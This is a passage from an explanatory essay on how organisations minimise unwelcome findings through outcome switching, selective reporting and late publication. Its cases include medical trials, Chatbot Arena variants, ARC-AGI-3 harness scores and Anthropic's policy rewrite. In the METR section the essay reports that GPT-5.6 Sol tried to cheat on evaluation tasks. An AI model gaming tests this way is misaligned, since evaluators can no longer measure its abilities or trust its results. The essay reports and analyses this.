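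Readers also cannot tell how far the sources represent their organisations. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to thezvi, so two dozen people would be less than half of 1 per cent of its staff even if they all worked there and none at OpenAI. The sources chose to speak to a reporter, they disagreed with one another, and readers do not know which of them had seen the test results. Some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, but IBTimes UK notes that Axios's report neither names them nor includes a response from executives to that charge.

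The Axios report is good evidence that people inside the companies disagree, but weaker evidence that the companies publicly say things they don't believe. Much stronger evidence of that would be a dated memo in which researchers told senior managers that a model was faking its explanations, followed by a public statement from the company that the explanations were reliable. No such comparison is possible yet for most of the models in question. Inc. Russia points out that their characteristics remain secret, and until the companies publish system cards for them, there are few specific public claims that a memo could contradict.

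## Analysis choices changed after the results are known

In some fields, researchers must publicly register a study's plan before they begin, so outsiders can often compare the plan with the published report. If the report departs from the plan without explanation, the researchers may have chosen their analysis because of the result it gave.

Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the one fixed before anyone saw the data. Suppose the pesticide company's scientists planned to compare how many people had a persistent tremor. They find 24 cases among the sprayers and 12 among the others, but report only tremors severe enough to need treatment, which affected five sprayers and four of the others. The figures are accurate, and severe tremor is a sensible thing to measure. But readers would trust the comparison less if they knew the scientists had chosen it after seeing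 the results of the planned one.

Undisclosed flexibility is a broader problem. Researchers have to decide whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data, which adjustments to make and which statistical test to use, and often they haven't written these decisions down in advance. An honest researcher can try several reasonable options and sincerely come to prefer the one with the most satisfying result. Readers who see only that option can't tell how many others were tried.

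### How trying several analyses changes the odds

At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent tests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent significance level is about 40 per cent for ten independent tests and about 64 per cent for 20, so someone who measures 20 independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing will find at least one apparent effect more often than not.

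A company that wants to hide a hazard benefits from the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. Trying several analyses produces this mistake more easily than it produces a false effect. Many studies aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the company tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one misses the hazard is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

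Both calculations overstate the chance of a convenient mistake, because analyses of the same people usually overlap. Ten nearly identical analyses would almost always agree, so running all ten would hardly raise the chance above that for a single analysis.

It also matters whether the changes favor the sponsor. If a sponsor made eight independent, undisclosed changes, each as likely to hurt the sponsor as to help, the chance that all eight would help is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. For this calculation, a critic should count decisions and not published figures, since a single decision, such as dropping one clinic from a trial, might alter eight figures. The critic also has to include every change, because leaving out those that hurt the sponsor would repeat the sponsor's mistake of selecting evidence to fit a conclusion.

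A single change can be just as revealing if the researcher knew what would happen without it. In Miller's ladybird example, an industry researcher tested corn that had been genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. In the earlier experiment, almost all the ladybirds had died by day eight. The industry researcher stopped after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybirds. Someone who had not heard about the earlier experiment might think seven days was an ordinary length for such a study. Miller's rule is that researchers should not stop as soon as they like the results, or just before they expect to dislike them.

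### The COMPare audit

Undisclosed changes are common even in the most respected medical journals. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published during six weeks in late 2015 in five of them: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, JAMA, the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each trial, the team searched the published report for every outcome listed in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They followed CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of guidelines for reporting trials, which allows authors to change outcomes if they declare and explain the changes. The team therefore counted any declared change as correct reporting.

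| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned main outcomes correctly reported as main outcomes | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported anywhere | 451 of 818 (55%) |
| Unplanned outcomes added without a declaration | 365 (5.4 per trial) |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

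One missing secondary outcome could be enough to require a letter, so the figure of 87 per cent sounds worse than it is. Thirteen trials (19 per cent) failed to report a planned main outcome, which is more serious. Goldacre and colleagues did not ask why the authors had made the changes or whether the changes favoured the treatment. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In half of the trials, switching had favoured significant outcomes.

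An undeclared change by itself is therefore weak evidence of strategic minimization. Unless most people who publish in leading journals are trying to mislead, many such changes must come from carelessness or a belief that they do not matter. Critics should look at how important the changed outcome was and who benefited from the change.

NEJM and JAMA rejected every correction letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, while the BMJ and *Annals* put all of theirs online immediately. The editors raised several objections:

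- *Annals* editors said that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already lets authors replace a poor outcome as long as they tell readers.
- NEJM and JAMA said they lacked space for every planned outcome. Yet the authors had found room for more than five unplanned ones per trial.
- NEJM said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The team found that this took between one and seven hours per trial.
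- *Annals* editors said that registry entries are often vague or out of date. JAMA said that inaccuracies in them were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries.
- *Annals* reviewed the documents for the articles in question and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials.

The objection about registries has some merit. The team found an earlier protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials and otherwise relied on registry entries, so some of the discrepancies may reflect a badly kept registry rather than a change of plan. Goldacre and colleagues reply that a plan too vague to check carries a similar risk of bias, since readers still can't tell whether the authors chose an outcome because of its result.

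The last objection is the strongest. Goldacre and colleagues concede that not every misreported outcome would alter a trial's overall finding, though they worry that tolerating harmless changes also lets harmful ones through. They did apply their rules to themselves, disclosing in the paper that they had added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol. They also acknowledged two coding errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified.

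### The ENHANCE trial

The sponsors of ENHANCE, a trial of a cholesterol drug, publicly announced that they would change its main outcome and gave a scientific reason. Merck and Schering-Plough jointly sold the drug, ezetimibe, on its own as Zetia and combined with an older drug, simvastatin, as Vytorin. The two products together brought in about $5 billion a year.

The trial tested whether adding ezetimibe to simvastatin slowed the thickening of artery walls, an early sign of disease. Its 720 patients had an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol. For two years, about half took simvastatin alone and the others took both drugs. The planned main outcome, or endpoint, was the change in average wall thickness, measured by ultrasound, across three segments of the carotid artery on each side of the neck.

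The last patients finished in April 2006, but by the autumn of 2007 the companies had still not released the results. They blamed the delay on missing or implausible ultrasound measurements. In November 2007 they announced that, after consulting a panel of outside experts, they would use only measurements from the common carotid, the straight lower part of the artery, as the main outcome. They said they still did not know which patients had taken which treatment.

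The companies' reason for the change was plausible, because the common carotid is easier to scan than the segments above it, and unreliable measurements can hide a real difference between treatments. But they proposed the change 19 months after the last patient had finished. Technicians had been scanning these patients for years, so the companies could have noticed poor images and proposed it much earlier.

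Blinding also offers less protection than it seems to. Sponsors who do not know which patients took which treatment can still see the average for all patients together. If they know from earlier trials roughly how much thickening to expect on simvastatin alone, they can estimate how the half who also took ezetimibe did. An overall average close to the expected figure for simvastatin would suggest that ezetimibe had added little. Disappointing averages can make a new endpoint more attractive even if nobody does this calculation deliberately.

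In December 2007, after press criticism and the start of a congressional inquiry, the companies went back to the original endpoint. They announced the main results in January 2008, and the investigators published the full report in NEJM that spring. Artery walls had thickened by 0.0111 mm in patients taking both drugs and by 0.0058 mm in those taking simvastatin alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding ezetimibe did not slow the thickening, even though it left patients with lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, at 141 milligrams per decilitre compared with 193.

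The other measurements of the arteries did not differ significantly either, so switching to the common carotid would not have made the drug look effective. This counts against the suspicion that the companies had picked an endpoint they knew would favour them, but it does not excuse the delay. For 21 months after the last patient finished, doctors kept prescribing the drugs without knowing the result. In 2013 Merck, which had by then merged with Schering-Plough, agreed to pay $688 million to settle shareholders' claims that the companies had concealed the result. Merck did not admit wrongdoing.

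A much larger trial, IMPROVE-IT, later gave ezetimibe's defenders some support. It followed about 18,000 patients who had recently had a heart attack or severe chest pain. Over seven years, 32.7 per cent of those who took ezetimibe with simvastatin died of heart disease or had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 34.7 per cent of those on simvastatin alone. Critics who took ENHANCE as proof that ezetimibe was useless had therefore read too much into measurements of artery walls. The companies could have released the ENHANCE results in 2006 and argued then that such measurements were not proof.

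### When a change is legitimate

A change of analysis deserves little suspicion if the researchers make it before seeing the results, date it, disclose it, and report the new analysis beside the original. The date lets outsiders check what the researchers could have known. Reporting both analyses matters most, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

Sometimes researchers discover a problem only because they have seen the results. Suppose the pesticide company's scientists look into the high number of tremors and find that one interviewer counted hands that shook from the cold. They would be wrong to leave the mistake in. If they publish the ratio with and without that interviewer's cases, readers can see whether it falls from 2 to 1.8 or all the way to 1.

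By these standards, ENHANCE was a mixed case. The companies announced the change publicly and said they were blinded, but they could have avoided much of the suspicion by promising from the start to give both endpoints equal prominence. The manufacturer of Synthroid did worse by waiting until the results had gone against it to attack statistical methods it had agreed to in the contract.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

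AI developers rarely register a plan before testing a model, and they have many more settings to choose from than a drug company has endpoints. They can also choose which model to test. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points more than another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

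Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

This can inflate a score because every score is partly luck, and the highest of 27 will usually reflect some good luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score takes advantage of this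 noise.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena points out that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. An 11-point advantage would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50 to just under 52 per cent, and a 50-point advantage would raise it to 57.

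LMArena adds that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do shrink the part due to luck, and 3,000 more would roughly halve an 11-point bonus, but they don't remove real differences in how well each version pleases the site's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena is right that helping developers find their best model is good, but a version chosen for its score on this site may be less impressive elsewhere, and readers can allow for that only if they know how many versions the developer tried.

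Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had submitted its own models to the site. They disclosed this. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the system can handle, it published its policy in March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. These are good answers to the charge of favouritism, but not to the charge of selective reporting. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies did not address developers' freedom to discard their low scores.

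In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests exactly ten would avoid the label. Singh and colleagues would prefer the site to publish every score permanently. Since September 2025, LMArena has also recorded all changes to its methods in a public log.

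Meta faced a related complaint about Llama 4 Maverick, which it released in April 2025. *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes the journalist Kylie Robison, who reported that Meta had sent the site an "experimental chat version" different from the public one, and had acknowledged this in fine print. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's disclosure was better than none, but few people who saw the ranking would have read the fine print.

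Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained the models on the test questions, calling it "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reports that he was leaving to start his own company, so he was no longer speaking for Meta. The two statements are compatible, since a team can pick the best model for each test without training on the answers.

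In these cases the developer stood to gain from a high score. A developer could hide a risk the same way, by testing 27 versions of a model for dangerous biological knowledge and publishing only the lowest score.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

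OpenAI began to argue for a different test set-up for ARC-AGI-3 after an unwelcome result. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. Puzzled, OpenAI's researchers examined the harness and found that it discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When they changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

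OpenAI would probably not have examined the harness so closely if Sol had scored 90 per cent, so it fails the swap test. But it published the old and new scores together and explained why the settings mattered. It also had a good reason to prefer the new settings, since its own products use them. It made this argument in July, over a month before launching Astra, so it did not invent the preference to improve Astra's score.

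ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses and label them clearly, but the scores can still mislead when people quote them without the labels. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives 99.9 per cent as its headline benchmark score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared that score with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The comparison made Astra's score look almost thirteen times as high as Sol's. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about eight times as high as Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

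The headline figure also reflects a choice of reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels, and 99.9 per cent was the best of the six results with the Provider Adapter. The worst was 96.7 per cent, so picking the best made little difference. On the Standard harness the results ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, so a reader would need to know the effort level to interpret any of them.

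Which harness is better depends on what people want to know. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. A regulator who wants to know how capable Astra can be should give more weight to the 99.9 per cent. A developer that told the regulator only about the 62.7 per cent would understate the model's ability.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had to decide what to do about cheating when it tested Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. Sol tried to cheat on some of the tasks. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

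| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each method is defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the standard method underestimates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

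METR identified its standard method, gave all three estimates for Sol and said that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Publishing only the lowest, 11.3 hours, could have made Sol look unremarkable, while publishing only the highest, nearly seven working weeks, could have impressed investors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Because METR gave all three estimates, readers can see that the answer changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on one decision.

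METR had less at stake than OpenAI, so its openness is not strong evidence of how a developer would behave. A developer could easily copy METR's method, though. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that developers report every score with its metric and prompting set-up.

### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

A developer can also change how it will respond to its test results without changing the results themselves. A safety policy resembles a registered plan because the developer commits in advance to certain actions if a model reaches a capability threshold. Relaxing the policy when a model is close to the threshold could have the same effect as switching an endpoint.

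In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also took on new duties, including publishing regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its plans for safety work.

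Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped training models. The company also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told *Time* he worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

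Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but the company already had competitors when it made the original pledge in 2023. To justify the change, it needs to show that it has learned something since then, for example that governments would not require other companies to pause too. The difficulty of testing is a better justification, since the company could hardly have known in advance how hard it would be to interpret results from much stronger models. However, uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution.

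Anthropic dated, published and explained the policy rewrite, so the change was not undisclosed. But Anthropic had already seen results when it made the change, because it had been testing its own models for years and knew better than any outsider which thresholds they were approaching. The timing would look much worse if its internal forecasts when it began drafting the new version suggested that the old policy would soon force a pause.

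Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by reporting the original analysis beside the new one. For each model it releases, it could state what both the old and new policies would require. If the requirements never differ, the public has lost little from the rewrite so far. If the old policy would have stopped a release that the new one allowed, readers could weigh Anthropic's reasons for the change against that release.

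## Late and missing publication

An organisation can play down an unwelcome result without writing anything misleading, by publishing it late, never publishing it, or ending the study before there is anything to publish. Suppose the pesticide company finishes interviewing its 800 people in March. If the report comes out four years later, anyone who knows when the interviews ended can measure the delay. If it never comes out, outsiders will notice only if they know the survey took place. If managers stop the interviews after 200 people because tremor already looks common among the sprayers, the company can truthfully say it has no finished study showing harm.

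Uneven caveats and switched outcomes leave traces in a published report. To notice that a report is missing, outsiders need a list of the studies the organisation began.

This is usually called the "file drawer problem", a term the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). Rosenthal described a worst case in which journals contain only the 5 per cent of studies that found an effect by chance. Almost thirty years later, he helped measure how much was missing from the published research on antidepressants.

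### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They specify the methods in advance and later report the results obtained with those methods, along with the raw data. The FDA's files therefore include the trials that failed.

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, by certified letter as a last resort.

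| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) to be positive.

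The drugs also looked more effective than they were. The researchers measured effectiveness as the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. The figure was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average patient on the drug does better than about 66 per cent of placebo patients by the journals' figure and 62 per cent by the FDA's. The missing trials misled doctors about how well the drugs worked, but all 12 drugs still beat placebo.

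Turner and colleagues did not know why 23 trials had not been published. The companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have turned them down. The researchers also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials whose results had appeared in those articles. The companies had given all the results to the FDA, so they were not hiding them from the regulator.

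The 11 trials published as positive against the FDA's judgement are harder to excuse, because a journal's lack of interest can explain a missing article but not the omission of the main result from a published one. Nine of these articles omitted the planned main result, which was not significant, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

A company might say that some of the trials were too flawed to publish. Turner and colleagues answer that the companies had ample money and staff and had written the protocols to international guidelines. They think such a company owes the patients who took part a public reason for not publishing.

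Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47 per cent) were published in agreement with the FDA's judgment, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The journal articles overstated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

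The improvement was uneven. Every trial of the two newest drugs was published in a way that agreed with the FDA. All eight exceptions were trials of the other two, vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. Of the seven vilazodone trials, journals published only the two positive ones. Desvenlafaxine's maker left one negative trial unpublished and combined two more in a single article, which reported a significant benefit after using a different method to account for patients who had dropped out. The separate results, neither of them significant, began on the fifth page of the results section.

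### Why unpublished studies must stay in the count

The published articles on vilazodone show success in two trials out of two, but the FDA's list shows that the drug succeeded in only two out of seven. The list supplies the denominator, the number of studies that could have produced a result. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the main advantage of the FDA's data is that registration makes every trial known, whether or not anyone publishes it.

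Even a bare list of trials helps, because it limits how wrong a reader can be. Suppose a doctor in 2008 knew that there had been 74 trials of the older drugs but had read only the 51 published articles, of which 48 (94 per cent) were positive. If all 23 missing trials had failed, 48 of the 74 (65 per cent) would have been positive. If all 23 had succeeded, 71 (96 per cent) would have been. A careful doctor would therefore have said that between 65 and 96 per cent of the trials were positive.

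But the FDA's figure was 51 per cent, which is outside that range. The doctor's calculation relies on the published articles being accurate, and 11 of them were misleading. A register can correct this only if it records the main outcome and planned analysis, not just the title, before anyone has seen the results, as the FDA's files did.

Without a register, missing studies are hard to detect. Statisticians often draw a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its size. Small studies vary more by chance, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If the disappointing small studies are missing, the plot looks lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the plots of the published trials did not look lopsided for any of the 12 older drugs, even though the FDA's data showed each drug to be less effective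 than those trials suggested.

Critics also have to count the welcome studies. If the pesticide company did ten unwelcome and ten welcome studies and left four of each unpublished, the four missing unwelcome studies are evidence that it often fails to publish, not that it is selective. Among the older antidepressant trials, 22 of the 36 that the FDA did not judge positive (61 per cent) were unpublished, compared with one of the 38 positive ones (3 per cent), a difference that carelessness would not produce.

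In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to report basic results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably helped, but noted in 2022 that more than $5 billion in fines under the law remained uncollected and that many journals still published unregistered trials.

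### How honest studies can mislead together

In Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's computer model, a propagandist misleads policy makers by passing on only the results that favour the worse of two actions. A simplified calculation shows why policy makers could not detect this selection from the studies they receive.

Suppose action A works half the time. Policy makers know that action B works either 55 or 45 per cent of the time, and at first they think the two rates are equally likely. The true rate is 55 per cent. A hundred scientists each try B ten times. In about 26 of their studies, B will work four times or fewer by chance.

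A study in which B works four times out of ten should multiply the odds that B is the worse action by

(0.55 / 0.45)² ≈ 1.5

This is weak evidence, but 26 such studies would each multiply the odds by 1.5, bringing them to more than 30,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. All hundred studies together would typically favour the right answer by about 500 million to 1.

A policy maker who thoroughly checks any one of the 26 studies will find nothing wrong with it. Even a replication using the same method would produce an equally disappointing result about a quarter of the time.

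Policy makers could, however, detect the deception from the number of studies they received, if they knew that there had been a hundred and that the propagandist passed on everything favourable to A. If B really were the worse action, about 50 of the hundred studies would have favoured A. Policy makers who received only 26 could therefore infer that B was better, even though they had not seen a single study in its favour.

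Larger studies also make this trick harder. If each scientist tried B a hundred times instead of ten, only about 13 per cent of the studies would favour A, and with a thousand tries, fewer than one in a thousand would. The propagandist in the original model also does better when studies are small. Many small studies with a few missing therefore deserve more suspicion than one large trial that everyone knows about.

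### How long unwelcome results take to appear

Researchers with no product to sell are also slow to publish disappointing results. In a 1998 study, Ioannidis followed 109 trials of treatments for HIV and related illnesses, with 43,708 patients. Two research groups sponsored by the U.S. National Institutes of Health had run the trials between 1986 and 1996. The median time from the start of enrolment to publication was 4.3 years if the results favoured the new treatment and 6.5 years if they did not.

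Most of this difference arose after the researchers had finished following the patients. They typically took 1.0 years to submit a positive trial to a journal and 1.6 years to submit a negative one. Journals then took 0.8 years to publish the positive trials and 1.1 years to publish the negative ones. The researchers therefore added about twice as much to the difference as the journals did.

These figures give outsiders a rough idea of how much delay is normal. If a company takes seven months longer to submit unfavorable results than favorable ones, it is behaving as publicly funded scientists did in the 1990s. Ordinary slowness cannot explain a delay of about seven years, like the one before Dong's trial of Synthroid appeared.

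The difference may have become smaller since then. Jefferson, Fairhurst and Cooper (2016), in *No difference found in time to publication by statistical significance*, examined trials published in the BMJ, JAMA, *The Lancet* and NEJM from June 2013 to June 2014, and found that significant results did not appear sooner than others. But they could measure delays only for trials that had reached one of these four leading medical journals. Their sample would have missed negative trials that researchers abandoned, or sent to a minor journal after several rejections.

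Ioannidis also found that the trials researchers stopped early had significant results, while those that dragged on often had too few deaths or illnesses to show a difference. Stopping a trial is sometimes the most ethical choice, for example when one group of patients is clearly doing better than the other. Stopping early is therefore suspicious only if the organisation had no such reason or also withheld the results.

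### Innocent reasons for delay

The simplest innocent reason for not publishing a result is loss of interest. Writing an article takes months, and a scientist whose treatment made no difference may prefer to begin a more promising study, without anyone ordering the result withheld. But a result that shows harm is interesting, so loss of interest is a less plausible explanation for an unpublished hazard than for an unpublished null result.

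Verification is another good reason for delay, since an organisation that gets an alarming result should check that it is not a mistake. The time needed depends on the work. Rereading 800 questionnaires might take a month, and repeating the survey might take a year. If the pesticide company says it is still checking after four years, it should be able to show what it has checked.

Patents can also delay publication, because in many countries inventors lose the right to a patent if they publish before applying for one. This usually delays good news, such as a new product or a better process, and would rarely be a reason to delay a report that an existing product causes tremor.

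Publishing the details of a security flaw can help attackers, so someone who finds one in widely used software normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, generally allows 90 days. This secrecy has an end date, and the people who can fix the problem hear about it at once.

All four explanations can be checked. An organisation that is merely slow will also be slow to publish welcome results, and one that is verifying a result can list its checks. Patent filings and repairs have dates. An explanation becomes less convincing if the delay outlasts the reason for it, or if the organisation publishes its good news within weeks.

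### Project 259

The sugar industry provides a disputed example of a study that ended early. In 1968 its International Sugar Research Foundation began to fund Project 259, an experiment by W. F. R. Pover at the University of Birmingham in England. Pover fed either sugar or starch to rats, some with ordinary gut bacteria and others with none.

*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia and cancer* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs what happened from the industry's internal documents. Early results suggested that sugar raised blood fats with the help of gut bacteria. Rats that ate sugar also had more of an enzyme that other scientists had linked to bladder cancer. Pover needed about twelve more weeks to finish, but the foundation stopped funding the work in 1970, and the results were never published.

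The Sugar Association, an American trade group, replied that the project had ended because it was late and over budget and because the foundation was being reorganised. These are ordinary reasons, but it still seems odd to abandon an experiment that had run for about two years and needed only twelve more weeks. The best evidence would be how the foundation treated its other late and expensive projects. The association's explanation would be convincing if the foundation had regularly ended those as well, but it would fail the swap test if the foundation had found extra money for late studies whose results favoured sugar.

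Historians have objected to reading the sugar industry's documents as evidence of a plot. In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), Johns and Oppenheimer discuss the industry's payments to Harvard scientists for a 1967 review that played down the risks of sugar. They point out that food companies commonly paid for nutrition research at the time, and that the scientists already had their own reasons to blame fat for heart disease. A modern reader thinking of the tobacco industry can easily mistake normal behaviour for a conspiracy.

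This is a good objection to condemning the 1967 review because of who paid for it, but it does not explain why Project 259 ended. Kearns and her colleagues have shown that the industry knew of unwelcome early results and did not publish them. Their case that the industry ended the work because of those results is weaker. The findings were preliminary, and a finding about an enzyme in rats is far from proof that sugar causes cancer in people. An honest foundation might have thought the results unimportant, though it could have let Pover finish the work to check.

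Meta and the plaintiffs suing it disagree in much the same way about why Project Mercury ended.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, the technology magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, such as the number of jobs it might replace. Futurism's *Closed Book* notes that WIRED relied on four sources, who said that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration.

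One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and went to METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) says that in a farewell message to colleagues he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then wrote to staff that he was not against discussing hard subjects, but that because OpenAI put AI into the world as well as doing research, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

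OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander publicly denied that the company had suppressed research. He said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist, and that the team did rigorous work on harms as well as benefits.

These statements are more compatible than they seem. A team can grow and produce more research while its managers hold back some of the results. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should publish a problem together with a plan to deal with it, which would be responsible. It could also mean that OpenAI should not publish the problem until it has a plan, which could delay bad news indefinitely.

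Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, known for his skill in managing political crises. Lehane's job gives him an interest in how research reflects on the company. That is a reason to look more closely at what the team publishes, but it doesn't show that he blocked anything. The team had recently published the welcome result that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Outsiders would need to know whether it had finished comparable work on job losses at about the same time.

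Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a related complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its publications "from so many different angles". A cumbersome approval process like this might delay welcome and unwelcome findings alike, and would be a sign of minimization only if welcome findings were approved faster.

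The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) gives another explanation for Cunningham's departure. The article, which drew on ten current and former employees, lists him among people who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

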